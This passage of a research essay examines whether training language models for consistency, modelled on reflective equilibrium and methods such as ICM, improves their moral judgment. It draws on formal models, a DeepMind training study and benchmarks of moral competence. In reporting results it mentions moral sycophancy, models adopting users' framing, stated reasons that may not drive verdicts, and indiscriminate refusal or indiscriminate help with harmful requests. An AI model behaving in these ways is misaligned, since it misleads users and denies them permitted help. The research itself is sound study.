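| All three together | 0.060 | 0.105 | wrong |

Two of the three orders lead to the opposite of the verdict the model would reach by considering all the lies together.

The exaggerated confidence causes this, not the sequence itself. The starting probabilities justify a confidence of only 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63 in the verdict on A and B. If the model kept that figure, C would overturn the verdict, and every order would end in "all wrong". Any confidence above 0.75 prevents C from overturning the verdict. Qiu and colleagues prove a related result about a method that answers questions one at a time and never revises earlier answers. At β = 1, the method draws each answer with the model's actual probability,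 and as β approaches 1, its results come arbitrarily close to the ideal distribution. The guarantee weakens as β moves away from 1, for example when the method sharpens each answer before moving to the next.

Some real training methods, including majority voting and ICM, sharpen answers, although ICM can revisit earlier labels. Developers can reduce the problem by shuffling the cases and, where possible, training on probabilities. They can also repeat the training in several orders to see which verdicts change.

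A defender of the original argument could count the order of the cases and the random seed as part of the starting point. The claim that the starting point fixes the result would then hold, but it would also hold for almost any computer program, so we would learn nothing specific about the model's dispositions from it.

The same may be true of people. A comment under *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a 2013 forum discussion, suggests that one person could reach different equilibria depending on the order in which she considers arguments. She might also reach none, if her views keep drifting as she revisits the same arguments.

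### The same dispute about people

Philosophers have long argued over whether reflective equilibrium leads people who start from different moral judgments to the same conclusions. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected in 2010 that the method is too weak to justify moral beliefs. They granted, for the sake of argument, that each person would reach a single equilibrium, but people with different starting judgments could still reach different equilibria while following the method correctly. Two language models could each become perfectly consistent and still disagree about when a promise is binding.

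The method was hard to test while it remained a metaphor about going back and forth between principles and cases. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into rules that a computer can follow. An agent in their model has a set of commitments C (the sentences it accepts on some topic) and a theory T (the principles that are supposed to explain them). Each combination receives a score relative to the initial commitments C₀:

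Z = a · account(C, T) + s · systematicity(T) + f · faithfulness(C, C₀)

Account measures how closely the commitments match what follows from the theory. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness measures how many of its initial commitments the agent has kept. Their weights, a, s and f, add up to one. The agent picks the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory. It repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

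Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process never lowers the score and always stops, but it may stop below the highest possible score. An agent can get stuck where changing the theory or the commitments alone wouldn't raise the score, although changing both would. ICM can get stuck in the same way.

The initial commitments also play two roles here. The search starts from them, and they are part of the score throughout. In language models, these roles are separate. In ICM, the initial labels are only the starting point of the search, and the starting model's probabilities are part of the score.

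Later simulations applied these rules to small, randomly generated topics, with faithfulness given only a tenth of the weight. Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, about three quarters led to exactly one. When two random starting points on the same topic each led to exactly one equilibrium, it was the same one only about a quarter of the time. The process brought agents closer together, but often not to the same equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium. They also found it surprisingly hard to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

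The results depend partly on the modeller's setup. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the model of Beisbart and colleagues with three variants and concludes that the choice between them should depend on the context. Random topics may also exaggerate disagreement, because real people share a lot of moral experience and language models learn from overlapping text, so their starting points should have more in common than two random sets of sentences.

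### Three replies to Kelly and McGrath

One reply is to accept that several equilibria can be justified. The logical connections between principles and cases still rule out many combinations. This is a reasonable defence of the method as an account of justification, but it offers little help to someone who puts the same dilemma to two consistent models and gets opposite advice.

Supporters of wide reflective equilibrium hope that its background theories will reduce disagreement. These theories should help when one person has the facts wrong. If two people agree on all the facts and still differ over whether a promise outweighs a stranger's need, more facts may not change either one's mind. Brophy goes further and suggests comparing rival equilibria by their scope and explanatory power, but people can also disagree about how much weight those virtues deserve.

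A third approach is to be selective about which judgments enter the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with David Lewis's permissive view, on which intuitions are just opinions and the philosopher's task is to bring all of them into equilibrium. For a language model, it would make sense to discard any starting verdict that flips when the order of the options is reversed. That would remove differences between models that come from noise. Differences would remain where each model gives the same verdict under every wording, and Kelly and McGrath's objection concerns these remaining differences.

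### Whether different models would converge

Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Betz and Richardson compared the moral verdicts of different models after training, but results from Alizadeh and colleagues allow a rough inference. On the commonsense items of the ETHICS benchmark, ICM's labels matched the answer key 86% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Mistral-7B. If both models labelled the same yes-or-no items, they disagreed on at most 18% of them (14% + 4%) and so agreed on at least 82%. When asked directly, the models had scored 65% and 67%, which guarantees agreement on only 32%.

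The guaranteed minimum agreement rose a lot, but actual agreement before ICM could have been anywhere between 32% and 98%. ETHICS also leaves out ambiguous cases, so the figures are compatible with two models that come to agree on whether to feed a dog expired meat but still disagree widely about white lies.

A proper test would require training base models from several developers on the same contested cases, many times each, with a different order and random seed each time. Researchers could then compare how often two runs of the same model end in different verdicts with how often runs of two different models do. If the rates were 5% and 30%, the starting dispositions would explain most of the disagreement. If both were 30%, knowing which model a run started from would do little to help predict its verdicts. Comparing the disagreement between models before and after training would show whether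 they had converged.

### What the start does fix

Despite these objections, the starting dispositions do fix how likely each set of final verdicts is, provided that the cases, wordings, links and weights are given, the model's probabilities form a single joint distribution, and the search is thorough enough that its first labels don't affect the result. These dispositions must include the connections between verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves, because the outcome for the kind lies also depends on how strongly the model associates the manuscript with the report.

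Even when the search is less thorough, the starting verdicts still limit the result, most tightly where the model is most confident. In the calculation above, suppose the starting verdicts on the manuscript and the report stay at 0.30 and 0.25, and only the verdict on the dinner varies. If the dinner verdict starts below 0.70, the model condemns all three lies, and if it starts above 0.95, the model excuses all three, whichever pair it settles first. Between those values, the result depends on the order of training.

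A developer can find this middle range without knowing the underlying probabilities by repeating the training with different orders, seeds and selections of cases. Only the verdicts that come out the same every time can fairly be attributed to the starting model. If a verdict varies, the developer in effect chooses it by choosing a run, and should be prepared to defend it on moral grounds.

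## Whether a more consistent model judges better

A verdict that is the same in every training run may still be wrong. Consistency training improves moral judgment only if the verdicts it keeps are, on the whole, better than the ones it changes.

### What removing a contradiction can gain

A model may call an act permissible when the options come in one order and impermissible when they come in the other. If the question has a right answer, one of those verdicts is incorrect. A model that contradicts itself in this way on a fraction f of such questions can be correct in at most 1 − f/2 of its verdicts across both orders. Cutting f from 14.3% to 6.6%, as Google DeepMind did in an experiment described below, raises this maximum from about 93% to about 97%.

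A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. A contradictory pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, and once the model agrees with itself, both are right or both are wrong. If training resolves a share r of all pairs, a proportion q of these end on the right side, and nothing else changes, then

change in accuracy = r(q − ½)

When r is 7.7 points, accuracy could rise or fall by almost 4 points, or stay the same. Arguing for consistency training therefore requires a reason to expect q to exceed one half.

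Taking the majority verdict across several wordings of a case can improve accuracy if the model's errors are scattered. Suppose a model judges a case correctly 70% of the time under each of three wordings, and its errors are independent. The majority verdict is then right 78% of the time. If the model makes the same errors under every wording, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If its errors are independent but it is right only 40% of the time under each wording, voting lowers accuracy to 35%.

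Another reason is that truths support one another. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that "all the true things are connected in the world" while lies are not. Queloz illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. If a three-by-three grid contains a single x, and it isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, then it isn't in the right-hand column, even if nobody has written this down. Similarly, a detective can expose witnesses who have agreed on a false story, because the story eventually conflicts with something she has established independently. A language model could in principle use such connections to fill gaps in its training data and correct errors.

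### Consistent and wrong throughout

A check that requires the same verdict on like cases can't distinguish a set of verdicts from its opposite. A model passes whether it excuses all three lies told out of kindness or condemns them all.

Consistency can also spread a mistake. Queloz cites the medieval philosopher Walter Burley's principle that a single false assumption, followed logically, can overturn any number of truths. Suppose a model believes that only beings who can reason have moral claims on others, but also judges that it is wrong to hurt a baby. The contradiction limits the harm the false principle does. If the model resolved it by giving up its judgment about the baby, it would become more consistent, but its moral judgment would be much worse.

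The detective avoids this problem because she has some facts that don't depend on the witnesses. In ethics, the equivalent would be judgments that almost anyone would keep, such as that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. Queloz suggests that developers could give authoritative sources special weight to break ties between equally coherent sets of claims. This is a sensible safeguard, but deciding which sources count as authoritative in ethics is itself partly a moral judgment.

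### Whether moral truths form a system

Queloz doubts that the argument from connected truths carries over to ethics. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, some of which inherently conflict, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict. Someone who believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that Prague is west of Paris has made a mistake, and should trust neither belief until she finds it. But someone who thinks that praising the dinner would be kind but dishonest may have made no mistake. She has to judge whether kindness or honesty matters more in this case. The value she overrules still counts, and may leave her with regret or a reason to make amends.

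Queloz quotes a 1978 essay by David Wiggins and Bernard Williams to explain why ethics might lack a hidden order. A physicist who looks for the simplest theory that fits the data hopes to describe a reality that exists independently of the theory. Wiggins and Williams see nothing comparable beneath human concerns, many of which conflict. Queloz adds that our values come from a jumble of historical traditions, so it would be surprising if they formed a neat system. Coherence training favours sets of answers with short descriptions, but if Wiggins and Williams are right, a short description is no evidence that moral verdicts are true.

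Kantians reply that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so when two duties seem to clash, at least one is not a real duty in that situation. Utilitarians reply that there is only one duty, to produce the most good, and that apparent conflicts disappear once we work out the consequences. Either reply would restore the system only for someone who accepts the theory behind it.

A better reply is that reasons can conflict without the verdicts contradicting each other. A complete description of the dinner could include both the reason to be kind and the reason to be honest, but it couldn't say that the lie is both permissible and wrong, all things considered. Pluralism therefore doesn't justify a model's changing its answer when someone reorders the options. As Nokhiz and colleagues point out, theories based on duty, consequences and character all presuppose that moral commitments don't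 vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equal. A model that faces such a choice can answer every time that the options are on a par.

The pluralist argument is stronger against methods that use verdicts on some cases to correct verdicts on others. If kindness and honesty don't follow from a single principle, a verdict that fits poorly with the rest may be a genuine exception. Queloz makes a similar objection to Feng and colleagues (2024), who extracted moral requirements from a language model and filtered them for consistency. He argues that if the requirements really conflict, the filter distorts the model's picture of morality.

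Queloz contrasts this with Kaleido, a model by Sorensen and colleagues that lists the values relevant to a situation. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido can list honesty and the friend's well-being, and score how relevant each is and whether it supports the lie. Queloz thinks that this helps people notice considerations they had missed, but that the person who has to act must still judge which matters most. In a companion paper, Queloz (2025) argues that the demand for systematic thought should depend on the reasons for making it. For instance, a developer who mainly wants a model to be predictable needs stable verdicts but not a single theory that explains them all.

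### If common morality contradicts itself

People's shared moral beliefs might be inconsistent even if moral truth is not. In *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, Brand Ballard (2003) notes that biomedical ethicists often assume common morality is largely consistent. If it isn't, he suggests, using reflective equilibrium properly may require revising ordinary judgments more than these ethicists admit.

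If the judgments most people share contradict one another, no consistent model can agree with all of them. Training for consistency could then lower a model's agreement with crowd workers even if every change were an improvement. A fall in agreement would therefore be a reason to examine the changed verdicts, but it wouldn't show that the model judges worse.

### Rewarding a model for its own best arguments

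The most direct evidence on whether consistency and good judgment go together comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind. The researchers hoped that rewarding good moral arguments would lead to better moral judgments. They trained a small Gemma-4 model with 4.5 billion effective parameters in four steps:

1. A larger Gemma-4 model extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.
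2. The small model argued each dilemma from five assigned standpoints: Kantian, utilitarian, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. It wrote eight answers to each prompt.
3. The same model judged which answer in each pair was better argued. It saw all 28 pairs in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. Training made the winning answers more likely.

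The researchers converted the comparisons into a strength s for each answer, using the formula

P(answer i beats answer j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ))

where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. To discourage padding, they subtracted 0.3 points for each standard deviation by which an answer exceeded the average length of its group. Training then favoured answers that scored above the average of the other seven.

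They also tested the original model without training but with four worked examples in the prompt. In one version they drew the examples at random from similar material, and in the other they chose examples that showed how to resist flattery or a change of framing. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Random examples | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
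| Verdict flips when the options are reversed (ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Model sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | not comparable | not comparable |

Training more than halved the flips and made the model's advice much more direct. It barely changed moral sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever tells the story, and it made the model slightly more willing to accept a user's framing and slightly worse at fables. Four chosen examples reduced flips and sycophancy more than training did, but with them the model accepted the user's framing far more often. It also called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. With random examples, it called 103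 of them irresolvable.

The ambiguous scenarios have no agreed answers, so the fall in flips can't show whether the model settled on the better verdict in each pair. The other measures have weaknesses too. The model scored its own acceptance of framing, and a larger Gemma-4 model found this fault ten times as often in the original replies. Both found it more often after training (the larger model's figure rose from 54.3% to 58.6%). The fable test has a single reference answer for each story, but choosing the moral that Aesop intended partly tests reading comprehension.

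Moral sycophancy is a kind of inconsistency, since a model that sides with both parties to one conflict contradicts itself. The study's contrast between consistency and validity is therefore partly a contrast between two kinds of consistency. After training, the model's judgments were more stable when the options were swapped, but not when the narrator changed. The model also became less stable when it compared other people's arguments. Its preferences flipped with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9%.

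### A new style, with no new doctrine

Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, the model began to write more as if it were issuing a ruling, using "must" and "should" much more often and "because" and "though" less often. Of the 22 writing features the researchers compared, 19 changed in the same direction under all five ethical standpoints. When the prompt asked for a Kantian argument, Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. The training evidently taught the model a style, and the researchers found no sign that it committed the model to one school of ethics. But because the prompts assigned the standpoints, this comparison can't rule out a shift in the verdicts the model would give without an assigned standpoint.

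The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for giving verdicts learns to do so in the easiest way, by accepting the premise in the user's prompt. The results with worked examples fit this explanation, since the examples also made the model more decisive and more accepting of the user's framing. But the researchers haven't tested whether the two changes occur together during training.

This training rewarded the quality of the model's arguments, not giving the same verdict twice, so the fall in flips was a side effect. The study therefore shows that a low flip rate is poor evidence of good judgment, but training directly for consistency might still improve judgment. A method that paired the two parties' accounts of a conflict would target moral sycophancy directly and might well reduce it.

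The experiment also covers only one small model, with one run per setup. Two variants, one using synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, reduced flips by a similar amount. Both were about 4 to 5 points more sycophantic than the main version, so the broad pattern doesn't depend on a single run.

### Testing judgment without a moral theory

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard. They think this is usually a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it supports them with adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

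A model that judges well should resist irrelevant pressure, such as a user's insistence. Resisting it isn't enough, because a model that gave the same answer to everything would do that too. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes an experiment in which users asked for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, alongside control cases in which refusal was justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok helped almost indiscriminately, even with many harmful requests. Both were stable without distinguishing the good rules from the bad.

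Researchers can combine both requirements into one score by taking the share of verdicts that change after relevant edits and subtracting the share that change after irrelevant ones. A model that never changes its verdict scores zero, and so does one that changes half its verdicts at random. A model that changes its verdict after 80% of relevant edits and 10% of irrelevant ones scores 0.7.

Someone has to decide which changes are relevant, but they don't necessarily need a moral theory to do so. Lazar's group wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement in which one important feature increases, such as the number of people who benefit. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a version more often as the feature increases. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and one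 base model scored 10%.

Some of the remaining failures may be noise. If a model's true rates for two neighbouring versions were 50% and 55%, samples of 20 from each would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. The test also works only where nearly everyone agrees on the direction, so it can't settle whether a friend's reliance on praise makes a kind lie wrong.

Short written cases may make it too easy to spot what is relevant, because the writer has already selected the important facts. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues list reliance on such cases among the main shortcomings of existing tests. Lazar reports that models did worse relative to people when the group added a lot of irrelevant detail to 12 cases. In a later test with 1,000 cases, distractions barely affected which features models identified as morally relevant. He thinks this suggests that models have nearly mastered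 the task in short texts, but acknowledges that the test may be too easy.

### Whether the reasons do any work

Good reasons are harder to score. In a benchmark called MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral dilemmas, and the best models scored about 60 to 70%. Lazar's group suspected that the models had answered a different question than the philosophers had. When the group asked models to write marking criteria instead, the scores rose as high as 89%. This suggests that capable models can recognise the considerations an expert would raise.

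However, a model can produce those considerations without relying on them. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers checked whether a model based its verdicts on the reasons it stated. The DeepMind results make this check more important, because the training rewarded persuasive arguments and the other measures of judgment didn't improve. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a recent *Nature* paper argues that proof of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale.

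Researchers could test a model's reason by removing the fact it depends on. If a model says that praising the weak manuscript is wrong because the friend will rely on the praise, researchers could add that he has already published it and will never revise it. The model should then change its verdict, become less confident, or give another reason that survives the same kind of test. If it keeps replacing its reasons while its verdict stays the same, the reasons probably didn't produce the verdict. Researchers could run this test without knowing whether the lie is wrong.

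### Consistency as a measure of philosophical competence

Oesterheld proposes using consistency to measure how well models do philosophy, and perhaps eventually to train them. For example, people disagree about whether insects are conscious, so it is hard to reward a model for the right answer. But they agree that it should give similar answers to two versions of the same question, and a computer can easily check whether it does. The hope is that a model trained to be consistent would also learn to think the questions through.

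In a preliminary experiment, he asked models to rate critiques on conceptual topics and compared their ratings of 398 critiques with their ratings of lightly reworded versions. To remove the effect of chance, he estimated inconsistency as

(x̄ − ȳ)² − (sₓ² + s_y²)/n

where x̄ and ȳ are the average ratings of the two versions, sₓ² and s_y² are the variances of those ratings, and n is the number of samples of each. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, both variances are 0.04 and n is 20, the result is 0.01 − 0.004 = 0.006. He then divided by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset, so that a model couldn't look consistent by rating everything alike.

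Across 32 models, those that ranked critiques more accurately also tended to be more consistent. The correlation was 0.38 without one extreme outlier and 0.19 with it. More capable models might simply be better at both tasks, so another test used GPT-5 Nano alone, with 116 combinations of prompt and sampling temperature. The correlation was 0.24, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In the same test on Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

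A correlation of 0.24 may still be useful. If it held across the whole range, choosing the most consistent of 100 prompts would reduce the ranking error by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. But training optimizes for consistency much more strongly than choosing among prompts does, and it can produce kinds of consistency that no prompt in the sample would. The DeepMind model, for example, became more consistent by becoming more decisive, without becoming a better judge. Before relying on consistency as a reward, developers should therefore check that the correlation holds after training, using questions whose answers experts can assess independently.
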